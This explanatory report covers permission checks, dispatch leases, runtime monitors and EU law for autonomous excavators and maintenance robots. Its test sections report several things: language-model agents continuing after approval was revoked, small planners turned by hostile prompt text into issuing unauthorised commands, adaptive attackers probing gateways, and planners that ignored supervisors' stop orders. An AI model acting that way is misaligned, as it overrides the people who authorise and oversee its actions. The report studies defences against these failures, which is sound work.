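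Driverless excavators are already at work. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that its machines were digging autonomously at several American sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada. A site manager sets the plan, and a learned model computes the movements. Obando (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that the cabs are empty. Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* describes a driverless excavator in Switzerland that is digging a 300-metre trench on its owner's land under a technical supervisor. The excavator's software comes from Gravis Robotics, which had earlier used autonomous machines to build pipelines.

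These machines apply great force and cannot always stop at once. In the simulation, the bucket carried up to 1.7 tonnes of soil, and the upper body swung through as much as 33 degrees while coming to a smooth stop. Assuming an ordinary reach of 8 metres from the swing axis, the bucket would travel 4.6 metres before stopping.

Some safety products can already slow or stop an excavator mid-task. Leica Geosystems' *3D Avoidance Zone system* slows the excavator gradually as it approaches a forbidden zone, which can be underground. Another system uses radar in the bucket to detect buried lines and stops the bucket about 6 inches (15 centimetres) away, according to Equipment World's *New Hexagon, RodRadar Tech Stops Excavator Bucket Before Striking Utilities*. The operator can override the stop. Both systems check where the bucket is but not whether the job still has permission.

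### The time-of-check gap

Suppose a site manager approves a dump and closes the dump area half a second later, and the excavator starts to move half a second after that. If the software checks permission only at approval, the excavator will dump soil in a closed area. Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested this scenario with the same timings. Permission can change between approval and dispatch, when the gateway sends the motion to the machine's controller.

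Software agents that never move anything physical have the same problem. An agent may read an approval, prepare a request and submit it after the owner has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 5 of them, an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed, and in the other 12, the approval had never covered the action the software carried out.

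Santos-Grueiro also gave five language models tasks in which permission changed partway through. When they were not notified of the change, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked it up. In a set of coding tasks, the owner revoked approval for 12 changes. A service that did not recheck approval applied all 12, while one that rechecked as it made each change applied none. The component that carries out the action should do this check, because a planner cannot be relied on to look again.

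Another risk is that a machine's software could combine parts of separate valid permissions. If one permission allows digging in trench A and another allows dumping on pad B, software that took "dig" from the first and "pad B" from the second would authorise digging on the pad. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) rules this out by requiring each action to be valid under a single permission.

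### From contract to lease

The excavator's gateway works with three levels of permission.

| Permission | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Mission contract | Permitted destinations and skills, with numerical limits | The operator issues a new version |
| Capability | Some or all of the contract | It expires, or the operator revokes it |
| Lease | One exact motion under one version of the contract | The machine uses it once, or it expires |

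The contract is the set of actions the machine is authorised to take. The planner proposes an action by naming a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. A trusted program converts the proposal into a motion, defined by the angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket at every moment.

The gateway then compares the action with the contract and the capability. It also checks where each value came from. The skill and the destination must come from the operator's command, and site observations may supply only the numbers that the contract lists. A document that the planner reads on the job therefore cannot change the destination. A physical test checks that the motion stays within the limits of the joints, the hydraulic cylinders and the oil flow.

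If everything passes, the gateway issues a lease. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, for the action, the motion, the measured position and the contract. It signs these together with a secret key. Dispatch then takes five steps:

1. Confirm that the signature is genuine and that the lease is current and unused.
2. Compare the fingerprints with the action, motion, recorded position and contract now in force.
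3. Check the operator's permission again.
4. Confirm that the joints are still close enough to the start of the motion.
5. Mark the lease as used and send the motion.

The software holds a lock during these steps, so a withdrawal can't take effect partway through them. If it takes effect before them, the dispatch fails. If it takes effect after the motion command has been sent, later supervision has to catch it.

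Leases on commercial robots usually do less. On Spot, a four-legged robot, a lease identifies the one program that may control it, according to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*. The program must keep sending signals, or the lease goes stale and another program can take over. The robot rejects commands that carry an older lease. This stops two programs from controlling the robot at once, but the program in control can order any movement the robot accepts. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system, numbers each permission and raises the number at every withdrawal, so a command queued before a pause cannot run after it.

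Expiry can cause a bad stop. If a capability has five seconds left, the gateway could dispatch a dump that needs fifteen, and supervision would then interrupt it with the bucket full. *DynaHarness* (2026), a system for robot arms, does not start any action that cannot finish within its budget. Heydari Shahna and colleagues do not describe such a rule, but it would be easy to add, because the gateway has the duration of each motion.

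### How far the joints may drift

An excavator's arm moves slightly while it waits. In the digging tests, the joints moved by up to 0.0033 radians (0.2 degrees) between approval and dispatch. They moved in all 52 delayed dispatches, so a gateway that required exactly the approved position would have rejected every one.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues therefore calculate a tolerance $\rho$ for each motion. The software samples the planned motion at 81 points per phase. At each point it works out how far the joints could be off before one of them reached its limit or a cylinder ran out of travel. It takes the smallest of these figures and subtracts a reserve for movement between the samples:

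$$a_k = \min\left(m_k,\ \frac{c_{1k}}{\ell_{1k}},\ \frac{c_{2k}}{\ell_{2k}},\ \frac{c_{3k}}{\ell_{3k}}\right), \qquad \rho = \max\left(0,\ \min_k a_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\Delta t\right).$$

Here $a_k$ is the joint error the machine could tolerate at sample $k$, and $m_k$ is the distance to the nearest joint limit at that sample. The travel left in cylinder $i$ (boom, arm or bucket) is $c_{ik}$, and $\ell_{ik}$ is the most that this cylinder moves per radian of joint error. The highest planned joint speed is $v$, and the longest time between samples is $\Delta t$. The formula treats cylinder travel as proportional to joint error, which is accurate for small errors.

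Suppose, as an invented example, that the nearest joint limit is 0.14 radians away. A cylinder has 0.10 metres of travel left and moves 0.5 metres per radian, which allows 0.20 radians of joint movement. The joint limit is tighter, so we use that. If the fastest joint turns at 0.3 radians per second and the samples are 0.2 seconds apart, the reserve is 0.03 radians and $\rho$ is 0.11 radians.

The motions in the study had tolerances of 0.096 to 0.115 radians, or 5.5 to 6.6 degrees. These tolerances keep the excavator within its mechanical limits but are far too loose to protect a pipe. At 8 metres' reach, a swing error of 0.1 radians puts the bucket 80 centimetres off course, more than five times the 15 centimetres at which the radar system stops it. Staying within 15 centimetres would require a swing tolerance of about 0.019 radians. The drift before dispatch would still fall within that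 limit, but during motion the joints strayed from the plan by up to 0.070 radians, so a site that applied the tighter limit throughout might need a slower or more accurate machine.

### Supervision and the computed stop

After dispatch, a monitor checks the permission every 10 milliseconds of simulated time. If the capability is revoked or expires, the contract changes, or a joint strays from the plan by more than $\rho$, the permission ends and the software computes a stop. Reopening the site does not revive the old permission, so the machine needs a new lease.

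To stop the excavator, the software computes a smooth curve for each joint, from its planned position, speed and acceleration at that instant to rest. It first tries a stop of half a second, then longer ones in steps of 0.05 seconds, up to 8 seconds. It uses the first one that keeps the joints, cylinders, oil flow and acceleration within limits at 41 sampled points. Where necessary, the curve also tilts the bucket back to its carrying angle to keep the soil in. A robot on a live line, by contrast, may have to let go before it stops.

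Industry already distinguishes between kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* lists three: category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the robot to rest under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops the robot but leaves the power on. The excavator's stop is closest to category 2, because the controller keeps holding the arm in place. Spot's operator can cut power immediately or have the robot sit down first, according to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*.

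### Hostile and harmless commands

The researchers first tested the gateway with no machine attached, using 552 hostile cases of 23 types and 120 harmless ones. The hostile cases included commands for places the operator had not approved, commands that relied on withdrawn permission, and motions that differed from the approved one. In 48 of the hostile cases, no gateway could have made an unauthorised dispatch, which leaves 504 that tested the permission checks.

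| Gateway | Unauthorised dispatches |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physical limits only | 504 |
| Contract limits, with or without physical limits | 240 |
| Full checks at approval, but only the lease's signature, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
| Full method without the link to the exact motion | 48 |
| Full method without the check for revocation | 48 |
| Full method, but with an exact match of position | 0 |
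| Full method | 0 |

The physical check blocked none of these commands, because the excavator was physically able to carry them all out. The 120 cases that passed the approval-only gateway all involved a change after approval, such as a revoked permission or a different destination.

The exact-match gateway was as secure as the full method, but it refused 24 of the 120 harmless commands because the bucket tip had moved 4 millimetres. The full method, which in these tests allowed 10 millimetres at the bucket tip instead of using $\rho$, refused none. With only 120 harmless cases, a true refusal rate of 2.5 percent would produce no refusals about one time in twenty, but refusals at that rate would soon show up on a busy excavator.

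The researchers also ran automated attackers that received each refusal and the reason for it, then adjusted their next attempt. All 5,120 attempts on the full method failed. The attackers got through every other gateway except the exact-match one. This is a strong result for the kinds of attack the researchers thought of, but it doesn't measure how often other kinds would succeed.

A separate test used two small language models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, as planners. Each model received 30 prompts containing hostile text under each of two sets of instructions. Without a gateway, 29 or 30 of the 30 resulting commands in each run were unauthorised. The contract check blocked every unauthorised command and allowed all 30 harmless ones. Today's larger models may be harder to mislead.

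### Closing the site with the bucket full

The digging tests used a detailed simulation of the machine, its hydraulics and the soil, in four combinations of depth and ground. They measured the outcome by where the soil landed, independently of the gateway's records. Scripts replaced the language model so that every gateway received the same requests.

When the operator closed the site between approval and dispatch, the approval-only gateway delivered the full load into the closed area. The full method held the load in the bucket until the site reopened, then dumped it under a new lease.

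The researchers then closed the site after dispatch, at ten moments between 0.8 and 17.3 seconds into the motion. The bucket starts to empty at 11.3 seconds. A gateway that checked everything at dispatch but did not supervise the motion let up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil fall into the closed site. With supervision, no soil fell there if the site closed before the dump. If it closed during the dump, up to 0.33 cubic metres fell, some of which was already in the air when the site closed.

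| Response to closure | Most soil in the closed site | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze the target position | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s |
| Computed stop, bucket not tilted back | 0.51 m³ | – | – |
| Computed stop, bucket tilted back | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s |

Freezing spilled the least, probably because the computed stop begins at the bucket's current speed, so the bucket keeps opening briefly before it tilts back. But freezing strained the machine. It held the swing motor at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the upper body overran and then swung back by as much as 24.9 degrees, compared with 0.05 degrees for the computed stop.

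However, the soil figures come from closures during the dump, and the torque figures come from closures during the swing. A controller could use the computed stop before the dump and freeze during it, when the swing has probably finished. Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not test this combination.

The right way to stop also depends on the reason for stopping. If a site has closed, the machine should keep its load and its balance. If a person has walked into the path of the bucket, stopping in a short distance matters much more than spilling soil. When the machine froze, it strayed at most 15.5 degrees from the point where it was told to stop, while the computed stop could take 33 degrees. The listed checks for the computed stop do not test whether anything stands in that arc. A real excavator therefore needs a separate, more abrupt stop for when a person is in the way.

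### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody has tried the method on a real excavator. The simulation paused the machine while the software computed each stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds of real time, but a real machine would keep swinging. The length of the stopping arc and the acceleration limit imply a swing speed of roughly 27 degrees per second, so the bucket would travel about another 4 degrees, or 55 centimetres at 8 metres' reach, before it began to slow.

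The computed stop would also start from a position the machine had already left, which is another time-of-check gap. A controller could avoid this by computing the stop from the point the approved motion will reach 0.2 seconds later, but the extra travel would remain.

Near a pipe, it may be better to move slowly. In *IL-ACT* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an earlier simulation of the same machine, a controller limits the swing to 0.6 degrees per second. By that study's formula, the machine would swing another 0.33 degrees while stopping from that speed, which is less than 5 centimetres at 8 metres' reach, plus a little for hydraulic lag. Turning the machine halfway round would take five minutes, so the limit makes sense only within the last metre or so. The accompanying report proposes trials on a physical machine.

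The guarantee against unauthorised dispatch assumes that the operator, sensors, clock and gateway are trustworthy. If the operator specifies the wrong trench, every check will enforce a contract for the wrong trench. The dispatch check and the supervision both rely on the measured joint angles, so one faulty angle sensor could cause both to fail (a common-cause failure). The tolerance covers only the joints and assumes that the tracks have not moved. If the excavator slides half a metre on wet clay, every joint angle can still be correct, and detecting the slide would require a position measurement from satellites or cameras.

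A slow clock keeps an expired lease in force, and the problem grows when several machines share a site. The system in *RegenHarness* (2026) also uses leases for robots but runs on one computer, and the paper notes that several robots would need explicit rules about clocks and the order of events. The 10-millisecond check starts when the system records a withdrawal, so if a lost radio link stops the message from arriving, the excavator continues until its capability expires. A short expiry limits that time, but the operator then has to renew the capability often.

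The study's most important gap for buried lines is that every interruption began after the excavator had finished digging and lifted a full bucket. If the teeth are still in the ground, the tilt that keeps soil in the bucket could hook a pipe and pull it upwards. An excavator stopped while digging should probably hold the bucket still, let a person look, and then back the bucket out the way it came in.

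## A software layer that approves or stops a robot's actions

The excavator's gateway serves one machine that repeats a few motions. A utility with several kinds of robot, each with dozens of abilities, would rather write one set of rules for all of them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026, since revised) describes a program for this, called a runtime governance layer. An AI agent plans the work and requests an ability, such as grasping an object, and the layer decides whether the robot may use it. The robot takes commands only from the layer, so an operator can change the rules without changing the agent.

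### The record attached to each ability

Each ability has a record that software can read. The third column of the table shows an example from Qin and colleagues. The fourth shows an invented example of what the same fields would have to contain in a substation.

| Field | Question | Grasp an object | Rack out a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must be true first? | Object visible, arm ready | Breaker open, current zero, tool engaged |
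| Postconditions | What must be true afterwards? | Object secured | Breaker fully out, confirmed by camera |
| Permissions | What authority does it need? | Manipulation | Switching, cabinet 7 only |
| Risk | How dangerous is it? | Medium | High |
| Rollback | How can the robot undo it? | Release and retract | It cannot; hold still and keep people out |
| Environment | Where may it run? | In simulation, or on a real robot with a guard | One named substation, bay empty |

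Preconditions are the same as start conditions. The record also covers what a robot is permitted to do, whereas the capability list in Equinor's ISAR covers only what it is able to do. But "manipulation" is far too broad a permission for a substation, because it would let the robot grip any handle it could reach.

Rollback is the hardest field in the record to apply to infrastructure. A robot holding a cup can mostly undo its action by letting go and backing away, but a robot that has opened the wrong breaker can't simply close it again, because a crew may have started work on the line. A robot also can't undo drilling into a gas main. For such jobs, the record needs to specify a safe state instead of a way to undo the action.

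### One request from start to finish

Qin and colleagues follow a wheeled robot with an arm that has to fetch an object from a workspace it shares with people.

1. The agent proposes a series of abilities: drive there, find the object, grasp it, carry it back.
2. The admission step looks up each ability and accepts it, rejects it, defers it or refers it to a person.
3. The policy check examines this particular use, including the target, the place and the force. It can allow the request, refuse it, refer it or modify it. Here it allows the grasp with less force and at a lower speed, because people are nearby.
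4. The robot starts, and a monitor compares the measurements with the limits.
5. Someone walks up. The monitor pauses the robot and passes the decision to a supervisor, and the robot resumes once the person has left. If the grip then slips, a recovery program repositions the hand.
6. The layer logs the request, every decision, the pause, the recovery and the outcome.

Letting the layer modify requests needs care in repair work. A robot can usually still hold an object with a gentler grasp, but a flange may leak if its bolts get less torque than the procedure requires. A utility could let the layer reduce a robot's speed but have it refuse any request with the wrong force or torque.

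If the layer crashes, all actions stop by default. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause failures when time matters, and time matters when a robot is holding a live wire.

They also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both the admission step and the policy check, and they found no exception in 240,000 logged decisions. The proof assumes that the layer is the only route to the motors, but real robots tend to have others, such as a handheld controller or a second program. In a companion paper, *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) had two programs send speed commands to the same simulated robot. With one program in charge, the robot moved 0.37 to 0.77 metres in four seconds, but with both it moved at most 0.08 metres and turned to one side.

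### A thousand simulated trials

The main test ran in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with six abilities and four sets of site rules, called profiles: relaxed simulation, restricted real site, space shared with people, and audited test. In about half of the 1,000 randomised trials, the agent asked for something forbidden. In the rest, the request was legitimate but one of six equally likely faults occurred during the action: too much force, too much speed, too many retries, a failed result, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming close.

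| Method | Unauthorised requests stopped | Faults detected during the action | Unsafe continuation | Recovery from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, applied beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety code inside each ability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Full layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 91.4% |

The revised version puts recovery at 90.7 percent.

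The layer stopped 480 of 499 unauthorised requests and let through all 501 permitted ones. The fixed rules caught missing permissions but not requests that were wrong only in context, such as entering a forbidden zone. The 19 unauthorised requests that the full layer let through included some that used a registered ability under a profile that did not allow it. The layer checked every request, as the proof guarantees, but still misjudged about 4 percent of the unauthorised ones. It refused no permitted requests partly because the simulation draws a sharp line between permitted and forbidden actions. Qin and colleagues expect some false refusals on real sites.

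They then removed one part at a time.

| Part removed | Unauthorised requests stopped | Faults detected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 61.4% | 92.2% |
| Admission | 46.8% | 61.3% | 89.4% |
| Policy check | 59.5% | 60.2% | 90.0% |
| Human approval | 77.6% | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| Monitor | 96.2% | 0% | 91.1% |
| Recovery program | 96.2% | 59.0% | 28.1% |

Most of these results are expected, because removing a part also removes the function it performs. Surprisingly, though, the system without the monitor detected no faults but still recovered from 91.1 percent of failures. The recovery figure must therefore describe failures that the software already knew about, such as a grasp command that returns an error. If the same rates applied to faults that the monitor has to find first, the system would detect and recover from about 0.613 × 0.914, or 56 percent, of them.

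### A thousand tasks that drift

A drifting task is one in which conditions change after approval, and unsafe continuation is the share of these tasks that carry on as if nothing had changed. The paper's most striking result is that this share fell from 100 percent to 22.2 percent, but at that rate about 222 of every 1,000 drifting tasks would still continue unsafely.

The monitor detects 613 of the 1,000 tasks and misses 387. Of the missed tasks, 222 count as unsafe continuation and the other 165 do not.

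The revised version contains a test that accounts for most of them. Qin and colleagues tried the monitor's sensitivity setting across its whole range, from 0 to 1.

| Sensitivity | Faults detected | Unsafe continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 79.6% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0% |

The two columns add up to 79.6 percent at sensitivity settings up to 0.6, and to 96.4 percent at 0.8 and above. The difference is about one-sixth, which is the share of trials in which a person comes close. The monitor responds to people only when its sensitivity is above 0.7. Below that, it apparently neither detects a person's approach nor counts it as a danger.

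In the main test, only the profile for shared spaces was above 0.7. About 167 of the 1,000 tasks involve a person coming close, and 125 of those (three-quarters) fall under the other profiles. The remaining 40 or so are probably entries into zones that the active profile did not forbid. The 100 percent for the simpler methods, by contrast, covers every drifting task. Counted the same way, the number falls from 1,000 to 387, which is still a large improvement, though safety code inside each ability already reduces it to 649.

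Ignoring people where none are expected would be a bad rule in a substation, though it might suit a simulation. The bays are meant to be empty, so the person to worry about is someone who has walked into the wrong one.

### Why the checks beforehand did better

The revised version adds imitations of two earlier systems, which Qin and colleagues built because the original code was unavailable. AutoRT, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to screen proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution". RoboGuard screens a robot's plans in two stages and, in its developers' tests, cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. The imitations stopped unauthorised requests about as well as the full layer did, but they detected no faults during an action because they only filter before the action starts.

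A check made before the robot acts compares the request with stored rules. The ability, target, zone and permission involved are all already recorded, so any competent program with the same rules should reach the same answers, particularly when the forbidden requests in the test come from a few known types.

A check during the action depends on measurements, but the simulation had no real ones. Instead, the monitor detects each fault at random, with a probability equal to the profile's sensitivity. The four sensitivities range from 0.3 to 0.9 and average 0.60, and the monitor detected 61.3 percent of faults. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and derive a formula for the rate. The 61.3 percent therefore follows from the simulation's settings and doesn't predict how real sensors would perform. A force sensor would probably do far better than the 69.1 percent the monitor scored on excess force,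 as the arm's safety stop did in the hard collisions of the bolting trials. A camera looking for people in rain or at night could do worse.

### The price of a sensitive monitor

Judged by the sensitivity table alone, 1.0 is the best setting because it detects the most faults and lets nothing unsafe continue. Qin and colleagues argue for a lower setting because a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. But their sweep counted only missed faults, so it doesn't show how many needless stops a high setting causes.

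The cost depends heavily on how often the monitor checks. A fault that lasts gives the monitor several chances. If each check detects it with probability $s$, independently of the others, then after $k$ checks the chance of detection is

$$1 - (1 - s)^k.$$

With $s = 0.3$, ten checks give 97 percent. The same formula applies to false alarms, with the false-alarm rate $f$ in place of $s$. Suppose a monitor checks 50 times a second and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. A one-minute task has 3,000 checks, so 95 percent of such tasks would stop needlessly. To keep needless stops to 1 percent of tasks, the monitor could raise a false alarm only about once in 300,000 checks.

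Requiring three alarms in a row makes a chance alarm very unlikely and takes 60 milliseconds, during which an arm at the live-line speed limit of 0.2 metres per second moves about 12 millimetres. This works if errors are independent from one check to the next, but sun glare that lasts one second spoils 50 checks in a row, and a camera that cannot see behind the pole will miss a person there on every check.

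### Permissions with a version number

*ECM Contracts* (ECM stands for embodied capability module, a packaged ability) extends the record and ties it to a software version, since a record can go out of date when the software changes. Its permission fields cover the zones the robot may enter, how close it may come to people, how much force it may use, and whether it may do something irreversible. The sample record for a precision grasp caps the force at 15 newtons. If a new version requires a permission the old one lacked, it needs new approval.

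Qin and colleagues use an updated grasping module as an example of why a module's version matters. The new version takes the same inputs as the old one, so an ordinary compatibility check accepts it. But the old version responded to a failed grasp by gripping harder, and the new one tries a different position. Beside a live wire, that could move the arm towards the conductor of a neighbouring phase. Their scheme would recheck every combination that uses the module.

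The 15-newton limit is set for the ability, so the site's rules must be able to lower it for a weak object, such as a rotten pole.

The checker also compares the assumptions two modules make about each other. In one test, a module gave a position relative to the robot's base and another read it as relative to the camera. The arm would have reached for a point 1.3 metres from the correct one, on a job where a live-line robot may have 0.1 metres of clearance. The mismatch is visible in the records before the arm moves.

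Qin and colleagues tested the checker on bugs that others had documented in ROS, a widely used set of robot software. They rebuilt the records from each module's published interface and asked whether the checker would have predicted the failure. It predicted 10 of 32 bugs in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, while the best ordinary check predicted 2 and 3. The checker accepted all 16 corrected versions that the researchers constructed and 5 of 6 real ones.

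None of those successes came from the permission fields. Neither collection contained a documented failure that a permission record would have prevented, and the paper describes that part of the design as forward-looking. The checker also does not verify that the records are true. In the one timed session, a co-author took 24 minutes to write a record and had trouble telling an ability's needs apart from its permitted limits.

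### Refusing to start

*DynaHarness*, the system for robot arms that rejects any action it cannot finish, limits the number of control steps each command can use. In one set of benchmark tasks, the whole attempt is limited to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. Picking up an object and placing it takes about 230 steps, and turning a knob takes a median of 211.5. After moving an object, the robot has about 70 steps left, so the system rejects the command to turn the knob and records why.

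On a power line, the budget could be battery charge or the time until the weather reading is too old. A robot with eight minutes left would not start a ten-minute job of stripping and clamping a wire. The estimate of how long a job will take has to be cautious. A robot that reserves only the median time for turning a knob will run out of time on about half of its turns.

A refusal can also lead to a better method. When asked to push a plate, the robot refused at step 10 because its gripper was too narrow, then picked up the plate and carried it instead. The full system succeeded in 74.0 percent of benchmark attempts, compared with 63.9 percent for a version that had the same skills but could not substitute or replan after a failure.

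A monitor should check frequently and keep an alarm set until something has responded to it, because a spike in force can last only about half a second. In a task to turn off a stove, the switch stayed in the correct position for about that long. Software that checked once a second and kept no memory of what happened between checks succeeded in 25 percent of 20 replays. With more frequent checks and a memory, it succeeded in 95 percent.

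DynaHarness also revises its own skills after failures. One revision passed its targeted test but then led to 79 fewer successes across five groups of stove tasks, and the developers withdrew it. If a utility allowed this kind of learning, each revision would need its permission approved again, as *ECM Contracts* proposes.

### Whether the robot obeys a person

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* tests a human override that holds risky requests until someone approves them. With the override in place, no unapproved request went ahead. Without it, 34.2 percent did in the first version of the test, and all of them did in the revised one. No people took part, and the simulation decided at random whether approval had arrived. The test therefore shows that the override holds unapproved requests, but not whether a supervisor would make good decisions.

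In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) had a simulated supervisor interrupt tasks midway with an order to stop or to work under changed limits. This was one of five groups of 25 scenarios in a household simulator. The others covered forbidden abilities, drifting conditions, recovery from faults, and software that changes version during a task. The study tested four planners: one designed only to finish the task, one that picked whichever action looked most feasible, one that wrote its own code, and one with a filter that enforced the rules.

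| Planner | Governance score | Tasks completed | Orders noticed | Orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Most feasible action | 0.72 | 89.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Writes its own code | 0.64 | 88.0% | 56% | 40% |
| With the filter | 0.94 | 69.6% | 100% | 100% |

Out of 125 tasks, the filtered planner completed 25 fewer than the task-only planner. Twelve of those 25 come from the override scenarios, where the task-only planner finished every task because it ignored the supervisor. When someone has ordered a robot to stop, an unfinished task is the correct result. Five more come from the version changes, where the filtered planner detected every change and broke no new rule, but adapted its plan in only 32 percent of cases.

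In the drift scenarios, the planner that wrote its own code detected 88 percent of the changes, the same share as the filtered planner, but adapted to only 56 percent. A monitor has to be connected to something that can act, and in the Merrimack Valley accident the Ohio control room was not.

The score of 0.94 deserves some scepticism. The same team designed the filter and the test, and took the correct answers from its own table of rules. All four planners scored close to 1 on recovery, so that quarter of the score does not distinguish them. The supervisor also always gives clear orders. In the team's worked example, approval to open a restricted kitchen cabinet arrives after 1.2 seconds, too little time for a person to study a camera image of a switchgear cabinet.

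### No trials on real equipment

Of the four designs, only DynaHarness was tested on a physical robot. A robot arm attempted four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cups and putting something in a drawer, ten times each, and succeeded in 31 of the 40 trials. *ECM Contracts* confirmed its predictions with working robot software, but on simulated robots and hardware. The other two designs ran entirely in simulation.

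Nobody has attached such a layer to a robot that touches live or pressurised equipment, and several of the conditions that matter most there are untested. Tests have not covered records that take a precondition from a utility's own systems, where a breaker's reported position may be wrong, or monitors that rely on a sticking gauge or a fogged camera. Nobody has crashed the layer while an arm was holding something it could not safely drop, or measured how a tired supervisor responds to the fortieth request of the day.

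The layer also assumes that an agent's work divides into named abilities. Many newer robot controllers go straight from camera images to arm movements and never request an ability. For those, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the robot's speed and workspace directly. These limits would keep an arm out of the neighbouring bay but could not stop it from pressing the wrong button on a panel.

A utility could first run the layer alongside a robot that a person operates, without giving the layer any control. The layer would log each request it would have refused and each moment it would have stopped the arm. Comparing this log with the operator's actions would give the rate of needless stops, which the simulations lack. To measure missed faults, the utility would have to stage them, for example with a training cabinet whose breaker stays closed when the robot presses the trip button.

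## European machinery law from January 2027

From 20 January 2027, companies that sell maintenance robots in Europe, or software that supervises them, must meet new legal requirements for their safety functions. The requirements come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, its maker must assess the risks, document how the design meets a list of health and safety requirements, and attach the CE mark, which declares that the product complies with EU law.

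The European Union's Machinery Regulation is still due to apply from 20 January 2027. In January 2026 CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements, because the technical standards that makers would follow were not expected until late that year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Machinery Regulation in July, did not include a delay, and a later paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same start date. Dealers may keep selling machines that makers placed on the market under the old directive before that date.

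The regulation covers a robot that operates high-voltage switchgear but not the switchgear itself. It excludes aircraft but covers machinery mounted on them, so it may apply to a drone's probe arm while aviation law applies to the drone.

### A robot that turns valves

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a wheeled robot with one arm works at an unmanned gas station. A planner based on a language model turns a written order into steps, and the arm turns the handwheels of 12 valves. A neural network processes the camera images and stops the arm if a person comes near. The robot may open a valve only if the pressures on either side of it differ by less than 2 bar, because opening a valve between a 60-bar pipe and a 16-bar pipe could burst the weaker one.

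The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning. If a robot learns that pushing harder usually frees stiff valves, it may learn a better grip, but it must not raise its own torque limit.

This duty is awkward to apply because the maker has never seen most of the valves. One workable reading is that the maker sets a ceiling and each site may only lower it:

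$$T_{\max} = \min(T_{\text{maker}},\ T_{\text{site}}).$$

If the maker allows 120 newton-metres and the site allows 80 for an old valve, the arm stops at 80. A lower limit isn't always safer, because an arm with too little torque may be unable to shut a valve during a leak. Valves that matter in an emergency therefore also need a minimum torque.

If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This rule is the regulation's nearest equivalent to an authorised action set, but it is looser because the maker could define the task as "turn valves at this station". That would let the machine turn all 12 valves when the order covers only one.

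The regulation also has an equivalent of the rule that missing data counts as a failed check. If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the machine must not start, or must stop. Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard or cause the robot to drop what it is holding. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A maker can therefore design the arm to finish closing a valve when stopping halfway would be more dangerous.

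The table divides the work for the imagined robot. The regulation does not list these items, so the division is an interpretation.

| Subject | What the maker must prove | What the network operator supplies | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | The arm cannot exceed its limit, even after learning | The torque that each valve stem can bear | Whether that figure still holds for a corroded stem |
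| Pressure | The check works, and a missing reading blocks the arm | Readings from both sides of the valve | Whether 2 bar is the right limit |
| Choice of valve | The arm stays within its defined task | A correct list of valves and tags | How narrowly to define the task |
| People | The robot detects them, or works inside a protected enclosure | A closed gate and trained staff | How often detection may fail |
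| Lost connection | No hazard at any point in the valve's travel | Which valves should finish closing | Which safe state suits each valve |

The maker must keep the technical file for at least ten years. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the maker developed and tested it. A national authority can demand the source code of the safety software if it needs the code to check compliance.

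### Protecting the permissions from tampering

The European Union requires makers to identify the software and data that compliance depends on and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. On the valve robot, this should include the torque and pressure limits and the list of permitted valves, which offers little protection if anyone on the network can edit it. Connecting another device must not create a danger. The robot must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

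The regulation does not prescribe a method, but the office that issues the list could sign it digitally, as the excavator's gateway signs each lease. If someone then changed valve 7 to valve 9, the signature would no longer match and the robot would reject the list.

A signature alone does not stop someone from sending last month's list again. That list is genuine, but it may permit a valve on a pipe that a crew has since opened. The list therefore needs a version number, $n$, which the signature also covers. The robot accepts a list $A$ only if

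$$\text{the signature matches } (A, n)\ \land\ n > n_{\text{last}},$$

where $n_{\text{last}}$ is the number of the last list it accepted. Even then, the signature shows only who issued the list, not whether it names the right valve.

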